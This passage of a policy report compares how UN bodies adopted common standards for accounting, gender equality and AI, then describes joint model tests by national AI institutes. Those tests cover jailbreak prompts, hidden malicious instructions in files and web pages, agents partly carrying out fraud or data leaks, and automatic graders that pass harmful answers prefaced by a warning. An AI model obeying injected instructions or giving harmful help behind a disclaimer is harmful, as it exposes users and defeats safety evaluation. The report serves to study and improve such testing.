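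The biggest change was that organisations had to record costs when they arose rather than when they paid them. Under the old rules, an agency that promised its staff health insurance after retirement could keep the cost off its accounts until it paid for the insurance. Under IPSAS, the agency has to show what it already owes, which may alarm member states.

The joint project had a budget of about $6 million over six years, with $1.16 million a year from 2006 to 2009 and $1.33 million for 2010 and 2011 together. With a handful of staff, it had produced 59 policy papers and guidelines by the end of 2009, and it later completed 18 training courses. Each organisation also paid for its own staff and software, and Biraud found that many had underestimated the effort. The UN had trouble funding its new software, which also delayed its accounts.

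The General Assembly approved IPSAS for the UN on 7 July 2006 without imposing the 2010 deadline. The other organisations in the UN system made the same decision within two years. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), which was not yet part of the system, followed in December 2008, when its governing council amended the organisation's financial regulations, according to IOM's *Progress Report on the Implementation of International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS)*.

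Putting the decision into practice took longer. Biraud's review of 22 organisations in 2010 gives the year in which each had introduced the standards or expected to:

| Year | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 1 (WFP) |
| 2010 | 8, including ITU and UNESCO |
| 2011 | 2 (IAEA and the Universal Postal Union) |
| 2012 | 9, including UNDP, UNICEF and WHO |
| 2014 | 2 (the UN and the World Tourism Organization) |

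No one fined organisations that adopted IPSAS late. UNDP postponed its adoption from 2010 to 2012, with its board's approval, because it was carrying out several other reforms at the same time. But an organisation could not adopt only the easy parts and claim compliance, because IPSAS allows that claim only for accounts that meet every requirement. An external auditor decides whether they do, and a bad audit opinion goes to the governing body and is visible to donors.

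IPSAS was not written with UN organisations in mind, and some of its requirements did not suit them. For example, the UN system converted currencies at a monthly rate, while IPSAS called for the rate on the day of each transaction. In 2009 the task force allowed organisations to keep the UN rate if they could show that it made no material difference, and arranged for mid-month corrections when exchange rates moved too far. In 2010, after complaints about excessive standardisation, it accepted that accounting policies could differ where organisations' mandates and regulations did. These exceptions did less damage than those in the earlier UN standards because an outside auditor still had to accept the result.

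WFP's auditor gave its accounts for 2008 and 2009 a clean opinion. The UN produced its first IPSAS accounts for 2014, by which time nearly all the others had switched. The move to IPSAS is the clearest example here of all four degrees of adoption, from endorsement to independent checking. It is less certain whether the accounts improved decisions, although Public Finance Focus' *IPSAS delivering a “more accountable” UN* (2016) reports that a UN budget committee thought the organisation could now assess its costs better.

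### A scorecard for gender equality

The UN's Economic and Social Council asked in 1997 for a way to hold the whole system accountable for gender equality. The CEB endorsed a policy in 2006 but did not endorse a detailed plan until April 2012. UN Women, the UN body for gender equality, wrote that plan, consulting the other organisations and testing it with some of them. *Review of the United Nations System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality* (Kamioka and Cronin, 2019), written for the Joint Inspection Unit, examines the plan's first phase, from 2012 to 2017.

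The plan had 15 indicators, such as whether an organisation had a gender policy, trained its staff and tracked its spending on gender equality. Each organisation rated itself on every indicator, using five ratings that ranged from "missing" to "exceeds requirements" and included "not applicable".

UN Women ran the scheme with the equivalent of 2.5 staff. It put the cost for 2016 and 2017 at $322,454, or less than $5,000 for each of the 66 participating bodies. Switzerland contributed $600,000 over several years. These figures exclude the participants' own staff time, which was probably worth much more.

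Governing bodies supported the plan to varying degrees. ITU's member states instructed its head to submit the reports and improve compliance. UNESCO's board took note of the information and encouraged further effort. An organisation that refused to take part would have faced no sanction beyond awkward questions, yet participation grew from 55 bodies in 2012 to 66 in 2017 and 75 in 2024. Many of these are departments of the UN Secretariat, so the number of autonomous organisations is much smaller.

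Several organisations doubted that some indicators suited their work. This was a mild conflict with their mandates, since an agency that coordinates weather forecasts has a less obvious role in gender equality than one that provides maternal health care. UN Women eased this conflict by giving nine technical agencies two extra years, until 2019, to meet the targets. In 2024 technical bodies still met a smaller share of the requirements that applied to them than UN funds and programmes did, at 63 per cent compared with 85 per cent, according to UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 Summary, Analysis and Key Insights 2018-2024* (2025).

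Checks on the reports were weak in the first phase. UN Women had about three weeks to review all the reports, and organisations could ignore its comments. Fewer than half of the staff who coordinated the reports thought their own organisation's quality checks were very effective. Only seven organisations took part in peer reviews. Kamioka and Cronin recommended independent assessments, which a few organisations had already carried out.

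The ratings nevertheless contain some unflattering information. Across all indicators, the share that met or exceeded requirements rose from 31 to 65 per cent between 2012 and 2017, but progress was very uneven:

| Indicator | Met or exceeded in 2012 | Met or exceeded in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender policy and plan | 38% | 81% |
| Attention to gender in audits | 13% | 88% |
| Money allocated to gender equality | 6% | 20% |
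| Gender staffing and equal numbers of women and men | 12% | 21% |

Organisations found it much easier to write a policy than to move money or change who held senior jobs. If they had simply been inflating their ratings, they would probably have inflated those for money and senior jobs too. In 2024 only 36 per cent met their financial benchmark. Most participants have therefore reached the second degree of adoption, and their practice is mixed. Kamioka and Cronin also noted that nobody had yet established whether organisations with good ratings did more for women.

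### Did publishing the scores help?

The ratings of individual organisations were confidential throughout the first phase, so public embarrassment is unlikely to explain the improvement. UN Women had promised confidentiality to build trust and discourage inflated ratings. It later published results by name, starting with *UN-SWAP 2.0 entity performance results 2018*.

Scores rose faster while they were secret than after they were published. They gained 34 percentage points in the five years to 2017. Between 2018 and 2024 they rose by 16 points, from 64 to 80 per cent, according to UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025), though these figures are on a slightly different basis because they leave out ratings that did not apply. Early gains are usually easier, so it is fairer to compare the share of the remaining gap that organisations closed, which was 49 per cent in the first five years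 and 44 per cent in the next six. The indicators also changed in 2018, so this comparison is rough, but there is no sign that publication sped up improvement.

Private comparisons between organisations may account for much of the plan's effect. Each year the head of UN Women sent the head of every organisation a letter comparing its ratings with those of similar bodies. Most of the coordinators found the letter useful for getting colleagues to act. Organisations also like to advertise good results, and would be less likely to publicise poor ones. UNICC (2026), which provides computing services to UN agencies, announced that it had won awards under the plan and had overtaken the average for technical bodies.

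Rankings offer little protection when money runs short. UN Women (2025) told the Economic and Social Council that 21 of the 75 bodies named limited resources as a barrier in 2024. UN Women Australia's *Our vision is clear, our movement strong, our resolve undeterred* reports that 42 per cent have seen or expect cuts to their gender staff and structures in 2025 and 2026.

### What the four cases have in common

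| | Radiation | Food | Accounting | Gender equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | IAEA and co-sponsors, using outside experts' limits | Joint FAO and WHO commission | Outside board of accountants | UN Women, after consultation |
| Who paid | IAEA and co-sponsors; governments for compliance | FAO, WHO and host governments | Joint project and each organisation | UN Women, Switzerland and each organisation |
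| How governing bodies accepted it | Each sponsor under its own procedures | Once, when they created the commission | Each approved the change | From formal instructions to taking note |
| What followed from refusal | Loss of IAEA help with a project | Possible trade retaliation | Poor audit opinion | Unfavourable comparison |
| Who checked | National regulators; IAEA by invitation | Importing countries and WTO judges | External auditors | Mainly the organisations themselves |
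| Degree reached | Written into many countries' laws; practice varies | Practised and checked, mostly in trade | Independently checked | Written into rules; practice mixed |

The standards with the strongest checks relied on enforcement that already existed. UN organisations had external auditors long before IPSAS, and governments created the WTO's courts to settle trade disputes, not to promote Codex. The gender plan had no comparable institution and made the least progress where change was expensive. This suggests that anyone writing a common standard should look for a body that already has the power to check compliance before trying to create a new inspectorate.

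However, these standards are well known because they lasted. All four had expert authors and support from senior officials, but dozens of forgotten standards may have had both too, so these four cases alone cannot show whether those features helped. UN country teams had senior support when they tried to share services, but it was not enough to overcome their headquarters' incompatible business systems.

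Earlier failures in the same cases are more useful evidence. UN organisations had a common accounting standard before IPSAS, but it achieved little because they could interpret it as they liked. Codex wrote food standards for three decades before the WTO agreement, and few governments formally accepted them. In both cases the subject stayed the same and the institutions changed little, but the standards became more effective after outsiders could penalise or expose departures from them.

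Outside checks may not fully explain the differences in these comparisons, because corporate scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made accounting a political issue by 2005, and world trade was growing quickly in the 1990s. The gender plan also improved greatly on its 2006 predecessor without any outside penalty. Its detailed indicators and annual reports seem to have been enough to get organisations to write policies and train staff. Penalties probably matter more when a standard requires an organisation to give up something it values.

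### A standard for something that keeps changing

The most important difference between AI and these subjects is that the thing being measured changes faster in AI. A given dose of radiation harms the human body in the same way from one decade to the next, although scientists may learn more about the harm. The 1996 standards allowed workers' eyes to receive 150 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and the revised standards cut this to an average of 20. The old limit was too high, but inspectors could keep using the same instruments and units.

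An AI test can lose its meaning even if its wording stays the same. Developers may train a new model on material that includes the test questions, or the model may have a dangerous ability that the test doesn't measure. There is also no standard unit for how dangerous a model is, as the millisievert is for radiation dose.

The procedures that worked for slow-moving subjects would therefore be too slow for AI. The joint radiation standards appeared more than two years after the interim edition, and the UN completed its first year of accounts under IPSAS eight years after approving the standards. If eight governing bodies had to approve each new version of an AI test, developers would probably replace the models it was designed for before the last body voted.

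Codex and IPSAS suggest that governing bodies could avoid this by approving a procedure and a group of authors once, then accepting new versions of the test without another vote. They would lose some control. UN organisations have only observer status on the board that writes IPSAS, and Biraud thought this gave them limited influence. A food agency might reasonably want the right to postpone an update that would interrupt an emergency operation, provided it published its reasons and a date for adopting the update.

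Frequent revisions would also make scores difficult to compare. WHO scored 82 per cent on the gender plan in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2025, after UN Women introduced stricter criteria. WHO attributes the whole drop to the new criteria, which is plausible, but readers cannot verify this from the two scores. To avoid this problem with AI tests, agencies could run the old and new versions side by side for one round. If a system scored 80 per cent on the old test and 65 per cent on the new one in the same week, the 15-point difference would come from the test. A later fall to 55 per cent on the new test would be a reason to worry about the system.

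Agencies would also need to repeat the test whenever a supplier updated its model, and their contracts would have to require suppliers to tell them about each update.

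## The record of AI standards inside the United Nations system

UN organisations already have a common AI standard for their own use, the ten principles that the CEB endorsed in September 2022. After four years, it is reasonable to ask how far they have put those principles into practice. Nearly all the evidence comes from the organisations themselves, which have more reason to publicise an agreement than to report that their staff ignored it.

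### From a UNESCO recommendation to ten principles

UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology then led the drafting of a version for UN organisations. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, its programme committee approved the text in July 2022 and the Board endorsed it in September, ten months after UNESCO's member states adopted the original. By comparison, UN organisations took 13 years, from 1980 to 1993, to produce their first common accounting rules.

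It probably helped that UNESCO's text was ready, that governments had already approved it, and that no other agency seems to have proposed a competing one. Endorsing the principles also required almost nothing of the organisations.

Six of the ten principles relate to safety. The table below applies them to the aid-screening tool from earlier examples, using illustrative questions that are not quoted from the principles.

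| Principle | Question about the screening tool | What each organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Could it wrongly deny a family food? | How many errors are too many |
| Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Does this job need AI at all? | Who may rule that a simpler method would do |
| Safety and security | Has anyone looked for failures and ways to attack it? | Which tests to run and what counts as a pass |
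| Human autonomy and oversight | Can a person overrule it? | Which decisions a person must approve |
| Transparency and explainability | Can staff tell a family why it rejected them? | How much detail to give |
| Responsibility and accountability | Who answers for a wrong rejection? | Whether anyone outside the project checks |

The other four cover fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, privacy and data protection, and inclusion and participation.

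The firmest rule, in the principle on human oversight, is that organisations must generally not leave life-and-death decisions, or other decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, to AI. A food agency could argue that this doesn't cover ranking villages for deliveries, though families in the village ranked last might disagree. Nobody is responsible for settling such questions for all organisations, so each one interprets the rule for itself. This vagueness probably made the principles easier to endorse, but it also postponed the conflict in mandates between human approval and fast delivery.

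### A framework for a model policy

In October 2023 the CEB's programme and management committees jointly decided to create a task force on the use of AI within the UN system. Its terms of reference (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024) required it to write a model policy that would help organisations "evaluate, direct, and monitor" their use of AI. The policy had to be consistent with the 2022 principles.

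The management committee adopted the resulting "Framework for a Model Policy" (UN Chief Executives Board, 2025) in October 2024, just over two years after the Board had endorsed the principles. Organisations could use it to write their own policies, but its adoption did not itself change any organisation's staff rules.

A model policy can still be useful, especially to a small agency with no AI specialists. If 30 agencies copy the same clauses on testing, they have something close to a common standard, but if each adapts those clauses to its own needs, the policies may share little except their headings. Agreement was similarly superficial when country programmes copied the outcomes of a Cooperation Framework without changing any projects.

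A year later, the management committee's agenda had no item on AI policy, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its fiftieth session* (2025). The committee spent much of that session on the budget crisis, but it also received information on the Digital ID, disability inclusion and accounting standards, so there was some room for progress reports on common projects.

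Technical staff did more work on AI. CEB reports that in 2025 its network of technology officials promoted a shift to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence instead of only answering questions. The network was developing principles for these systems while piloting them. Cybersecurity staff were also working on joint guidance about the safety and security risks of AI on mobile devices. Specialists may well write better guidance than a senior committee would, but they cannot require their own organisations to follow it.

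### Policies in individual organisations

Nobody seems to have published a count of the UN organisations that have their own AI policy. CEB's 2025 overview gives the number of organisations that use the Digital ID and the number of AI initiatives across the system, but no figure for policies. The share of organisations that have written the standard into their own rules is therefore unknown.

There is some indirect evidence that many UN organisations have not turned the model policy into clear instructions. In February 2026 a committee of FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, discussed AI at a meeting attended by associations from FAO, the IAEA, WHO and more than a dozen other organisations. FICSA's *Report of the Standing Committee on Human Resources Management* (2026) lists the need for "organizational policy, training and guidance" among the main issues, and the federation was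 encouraging every organisation to set up a framework for making staff aware of AI. This is only a hint, since staff representatives might ask for better rules even where rules exist, but they would probably have less reason to ask if most organisations had already issued clear instructions.

The public examples differ in what they require. WFP's AI strategy for 2025 to 2027, which the agency describes as the first of its kind for the United Nations, sets aims for using AI across its operations. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) describes more practical tools. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, had drawn up risk categories for judging commercial AI products. Technology staff from several organisations had written a questionnaire called PRISM for evaluating proposed AI projects and choosing which to pursue. These tools give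 buyers and project managers more specific guidance than an instruction to do no harm, but an organisation can use them without having a policy that requires its staff to do so.

In one small case, the ILO's training centre in Turin applied the principles to a chatbot it built, AnswerMate, which answers staff questions about the centre's internal rules. The chatbot retrieves relevant passages from official documents and gives them to a language model to write an answer. The centre's one-page description (ITCILO, 2024) lists the 2022 principles and UN data privacy as the chatbot's principles, and lists its guardrails separately: a disclaimer about the chatbot's limits, an "AI manifesto" and monitoring by the people responsible for the documents. Access requires a password.

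This is modest evidence of practice. The developers were citing the principles by March 2024, before the model policy existed, but a careful team would probably have added a disclaimer and a password anyway. A wrong answer about travel expenses is also much less serious than a wrong decision about food aid. The description comes from the centre that built the tool.

UN organisations might reach a common standard without first writing matching policies. They already use mutual recognition, in which one organisation relies on another's administrative work instead of repeating it. If WIPO had assessed an AI supplier, for example, the food agency could accept WIPO's findings. Both would then be applying the same test, even if their policies differed. The UN Chief Executives Board reports that cybersecurity staff identified security reviews of suppliers as a shared service in high demand. It also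 reports that in 2025 officials surveyed the bottlenecks in mutual recognition and planned a working group on its legal and audit problems.

### Whether anyone has checked

No published audit appears to have tested a UN organisation's AI systems against the 2022 principles. The nearest equivalent is an evaluation of digital transformation across the Secretariat by the UN's internal oversight office (OIOS, 2026). The office asked 41 entities to comment on its draft. It designed the evaluation mainly to help the Secretariat learn, and did not cover the specialised agencies.

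The Joint Inspection Unit can look at the whole United Nations system. Its plans for 2026 include reviews of data governance and digital transformation. Either review could examine AI, but neither is about AI alone.

If the inspectors propose common AI rules, past responses suggest a mixed reception. Organisations have usually carried out the recommendations they accepted on coordination, and they implemented about 65 per cent of all that the Unit issued in that category. Recommendations on coherence and harmonisation are closer to what a common standard requires. Organisations accepted 71.8 per cent of these and implemented 73.9 per cent of the ones they accepted, or about 53 per cent of all that were issued, so agencies apparently find it easier to work together than to do things in the same way.

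The lack of policies also makes auditing harder. An auditor can establish whether staff ran a test that their rules required, but has no set criterion for judging whether they met a principle such as "do no harm". If an organisation has endorsed the principles but written no rules of its own, the auditor has very little to check.

### The working group on AI

The principles came from a working group, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO, that the CEB's programme committee set up in October 2020. Its tasks were to exchange information, build expertise inside the UN system, support existing work and help agencies cooperate in assisting governments, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. None of these tasks required it to check whether organisations followed what it wrote.

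More than 40 organisations belonged to the group when it prepared the 2024 white paper. The CEB's committees had asked for the paper in October 2023, and the programme committee approved it the following March. The CEB argued that no single institutional model suits all the tasks of AI governance and that the UN should continue with a "networked approach". This view is reasonable but predictable, since each member organisation had a role in the existing network. The paper's recommendation on testing was bolder. It proposed using sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new systems, to develop common methods of assessing AI risks.

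Even the paper's formal status is a little unclear. According to a note in the paper, the Board "welcomed" it, but according to the Board's own history of the group, the Board endorsed it. The difference has no practical effect here, because neither welcoming nor endorsing the paper obliged anyone to act. It would matter more for a text that organisations were supposed to follow.

In October 2024 the programme committee extended the group for 12 months and asked for a few practical products. The main one was the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable catalogue of more than 700 AI initiatives from over 50 organisations. An official who wants a translation tool can now look for one that another agency has built. This should reduce accidental duplication, but it will do less when two agencies know about each other's projects and each wants its own. CEB does not report whether any organisation has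 dropped or merged a project because of the hub.

### Why the committee ended the group's mandate

The programme committee ended the group's mandate at its meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) gives as reasons that the committee's subsidiary bodies are temporary and that they exist for coordination inside the UN system. The committee's chair had announced in April that the group would not continue, following guidance from the Secretary-General, who chairs the Board.

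Both reasons are plausible. The group had been temporary from the start, although it lasted five years. The committee also treated organised crime, another subject on the same agenda, in much the same way as AI. It had created a temporary team on organised crime in 2024, and the follow-up to that team's work was also moving to a mechanism outside the committee, under the UN's drugs and crime office.

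The group's work was also becoming less internal. In August 2025 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI by drawing on capacities across the UN system, including the working group. The group's parent committee had announced the group's end four months earlier.

The committee's report contains no direct evidence of a turf dispute, though a reader could suspect one because the Secretariat had recently gained an office for digital technologies that reports to the Secretary-General. Members praised the group, widely agreed that the system still needed coordination on AI, and strongly supported a proposal from ITU and UNESCO to continue the group as an independent mechanism. But such reports seldom describe quarrels, so the absence of one here is only weak evidence against a dispute.

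The group has kept its name, but it no longer depends on a committee to renew its mandate every year or so, and it can work more openly with governments. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes it as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with more than 50 member organisations and a secretariat provided jointly by ITU and UNESCO.

The new mechanism has probably also lost the old group's route to the Board. In 2022 the group's draft principles went to its parent committee and then to the Board, where the heads of organisations endorsed them. A future AI standard from the new mechanism would need a committee or an agency head to bring it to the Board. The programme committee's formal decision also covered only the end of the old mandate, while its support for the successor appears in the summary of the discussion. The mechanism therefore depends mainly on two agencies'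 willingness to staff it and on the other members' willingness to attend. That may be enough for exchanging information, but it seems a weak basis for a standard that involves agencies giving something up.

### Overlapping mandates

At least four UN bodies have a strong claim to work on AI across many sectors.

| Body | Main claim | Where the claim comes from | Role in common work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
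| ITU | Technical standards | Its member states, including a 2022 resolution on AI | Joint leader of the working group; compiles the count of UN AI projects |
| UNESCO | Ethics | Its member states' recommendation of 2021 | Joint leader of the working group and of the drafting of the principles |
| UN human rights office | Effects on human rights | The General Assembly, which created the post of High Commissioner in 1993 | Takes part in the programme committee; did not lead the group |
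| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Digital policy across the UN | The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024 | Works alongside the group on coordination |

ITU and UNESCO led the group together without dividing the subject between them, but they divided some of the work in a way that suits each agency's strengths. UNESCO helped draft the principles, while ITU counts projects and hosts the hub on the website of its AI for Good programme. ITU must also satisfy its own members. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) describes for them its AI activities under the resolution they adopted in 2022.

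The division is harder to maintain for a safety test. Engineers can measure how often a screening tool wrongly rejects families, which looks like a job for ITU, but someone must then decide whether an error rate of 2 per cent is acceptable, which seems to fall to UNESCO. If separate groups do this work, the engineers may measure something that the ethicists did not ask about. ITU also both writes standards for AI and promotes its use, a combination that critics of the IAEA have long objected to in nuclear energy.

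The human rights office can disagree with both about whether a system should be used at all. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. A technical standard might make facial recognition more accurate and easier to connect to other systems, but the office might still object to any police use of it in public places. The 2022 principles and the white paper both refer to human rights, but neither establishes which body's view prevails when a system passes the technical test and still threatens people's rights.

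The most direct overlap is in coordination. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked for an office to help coordinate digital matters across the UN system. ITU and UNESCO now provide the secretariat for a mechanism that coordinates AI across the same system. At the meeting in Vienna, members called for the office and the mechanism to complement each other, and made the same point about the UN's computing centre and the Internet Governance Forum. The digital technologies office is not on the list of participants.

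The two mandates conflict as written, but there is no public evidence of a dispute between the two sides. They could divide the work fairly easily. For example, the digital technologies office could handle negotiations between governments while the mechanism compared how organisations test their own systems. Nobody is clearly responsible for that comparison now, because the working group came from the programme committee and the model policy from the management committee. An agency that wants to know how others apply the principles could reasonably ask either committee or the digital technologies office.

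### The growth of use and the growth of rules

ITU publishes the only regular count of AI projects across the UN system. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) gives 406 projects for 2023 and 729 for 2024, a rise of 80 per cent. In the same period, the UN system added a framework for a model policy to its one existing set of principles.

The increase in reported AI projects probably overstates the increase in AI use. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) draws on contributions from 53 organisations, including six first-time contributors. Organisations reported about 14 projects each on average, so if the six were typical, they account for roughly 80, or a quarter, of the 323 additional projects. Organisations also have a reason to relabel existing work as AI when donors are interested in AI.

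ITU's count of AI projects may include some that are not AI systems. Its examples range from humanitarian applications and climate modelling to education initiatives and governance pilots. The task force's 2024 report on operational use separated practical applications from activities such as research papers, training courses, conferences and policies. If ITU's total contains a similar mixture, some of the growth in "use" is growth in writing and talking about AI, including writing rules for it.

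On the other hand, the count must miss a lot of everyday use. FICSA's committee heard that staff were using AI to write minutes, draft texts, analyse data and translate. Few people would register such use as a project, but a staff member who pastes a refugee's file into a public chatbot may create a greater risk than many of the projects ITU lists.

Budget cuts add to the pressure to use AI. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that both pressures are leading agencies to expand their use of it. FICSA's committee worried that managers would use AI to justify cutting posts and increasing workloads. Organisations have also looked for savings in management and administration, which make up 14 per cent of the system's spending. Most of the people who would write an AI policy and train staff to follow it work in those departments. Budget cuts may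 therefore delay the work of making AI safe even as its use grows faster.

One good policy can cover every AI system an agency runs, so the number of rules does not have to grow as fast as the number of projects. A better measure would be the share of AI systems that have been tested and are covered by a binding policy. Nobody publishes this figure for the UN. The US federal lists of AI uses come closer, because outsiders can at least see which entries lack information about safeguards.

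The UN's hub could provide something similar without a new institution. Each entry could state which policy applies to the project, whether anyone has tested the system, and whether the tester was independent of the team that built it. Nobody could force organisations to fill in these fields, but blanks would still be informative to a food agency choosing between two screening tools.

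## Joint testing and shared reporting among national AI institutes and companies

UN organisations have agreed on AI principles but not on how to test for them. National AI safety institutes, the government offices that study and test advanced AI, have run the same tests together without agreeing on what result would be acceptable. Some companies have begun to answer a common questionnaire about their safety practices. Participation in the joint tests and the questionnaire is voluntary.

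### Ten members and no treaty

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it with a short *Mission statement* (2024) rather than a treaty. In it, they planned to share research, work towards common testing practices, develop shared approaches to interpreting results, and involve other countries. They would do this "in line with our mandates" and, in most cases, only "as appropriate", so a member could do nothing without breaking a promise. Even the agreements between the UN and its specialised agencies go further, since they commit the parties to consult each other.

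In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that the UK will coordinate the network. The UK and the US had removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

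The network's aims became narrower too. It published its first common guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guidance did not cover how to interpret results, which members had planned in 2024 to work on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members the network had at its launch. The members intended to work next on tests of AI agents.

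### One model, three sets of scores

The institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, on well-known public tests. These were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to compare their procedures. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

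| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, before joint debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The maths scores differed even though all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples. By sharing their code and logs, the institutes traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model was allowed to write. A question is marked wrong if the software misses a correct answer or the model runs out of space before giving one. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries on the initial scores.

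The gap in reading comprehension arose mostly because the US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The US score is probably closer to the best the model can do, and the other scores to what it does without much help. Either could be the right thing to measure, but an agency that compared scores across countries would mostly be measuring the difference in prompts.

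The later guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals with this by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should always be the same, but prompts and settings should be the same only for some purposes. If an agency wants to know how a chatbot will serve the public, it should use the kind of questions the public will ask. To find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, it should try to get the best performance out of each model, which may require different prompts for different models.

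In the second case, evaluators would still have to agree on how much effort to put into testing. If one institute spends a day improving its prompts and another spends a month, the second may find a dangerous ability that the first missed. A shared threshold would then be stricter in the country whose institute worked harder.

### Ten languages, with one institute running the tests

The US institute had also tested Llama in 14 languages during the pilot, but the worked examples were only in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and they relied on them in the second exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages ranging from French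 to Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. The other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. Across the languages, human reviewers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

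Because one institute ran nearly everything, discrepancies like those in the pilot were much less likely. The main disagreement was between the human reviewers and a third language model that marked the same answers automatically. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Most often, a tested model had begun with a warning but then given harmful information, and the third model had marked the answer as acceptable because of the warning.

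Such errors can change a result considerably. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers found 81 of a model's answers unacceptable, but the automatic judge flagged only 41 of these. An institute using human reviewers would have reported a failure rate of 20 per cent, while one using the automatic judge would have reported 10 per cent for the same answers.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One asked for help with copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. The English version of another prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version only asked it to "copy" the handwriting. Reviewers also differed in strictness. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences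 in the answers, but the rest may come from the reviewers.

The UK led separate cybersecurity tests in English and in Japanese and Korean translation. The members agreed on prompts and software before starting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the pilot, when members had to find the causes of their differences afterwards.

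### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The United States is not among them, although the participants used test code from the US institute.

Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data was at risk. Kenya wrote some new tasks, France contributed an existing test, and members again reviewed the languages they knew. One agent passed an average of about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent.

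Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. Two automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents started a harmful task, then paused to ask the user a question. The reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a judge sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

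Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 50, carries out 20 and pauses partway through 30. An institute that counts only refusals as passes would report a pass rate of 50 per cent, while one that also counts pauses would report 80 per cent. Both could describe their standard as "the agent must not carry out harmful requests", but they would be applying different standards until they agreed on how to score the pauses.

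A pass could also be misleading. Agents tested in Farsi sometimes did not follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, and the Canadian reviewers thought this was because the agents were bad at following instructions in Farsi. If so, a more capable model could do worse on this test.

The UK again led the cybersecurity tests, running them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. All three started from the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit on how much text an agent could use. Each then changed different settings to see which affected the results. The results depended heavily on the choice of test and little on most of these settings, though increasing the randomness of the output reduced one model's success rate. The detailed analysis identifies that model as Model E, but the summary of findings lists it as Model F, so anyone who read only the summary would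 adjust the wrong model.

Some tasks were faulty. On one of the two tests, 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's showed signs of problems with the test environment. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used this task would have made the same mistake, and their matching scores would have seemed to confirm the result. This is a drawback of common tests and a reason for institutes to keep some of their own.

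Seah and colleagues compare models and settings in these cybersecurity tests, not institutes. The 2024 pilot therefore remains the best evidence of how closely institutes agree when they work separately, though it covered only three institutes and one model. In the later exercises, members got more consistent results mainly by dividing the work and sharing software. That is a sensible way to run a test, but it does not show that ten institutes would reach the same conclusion separately.

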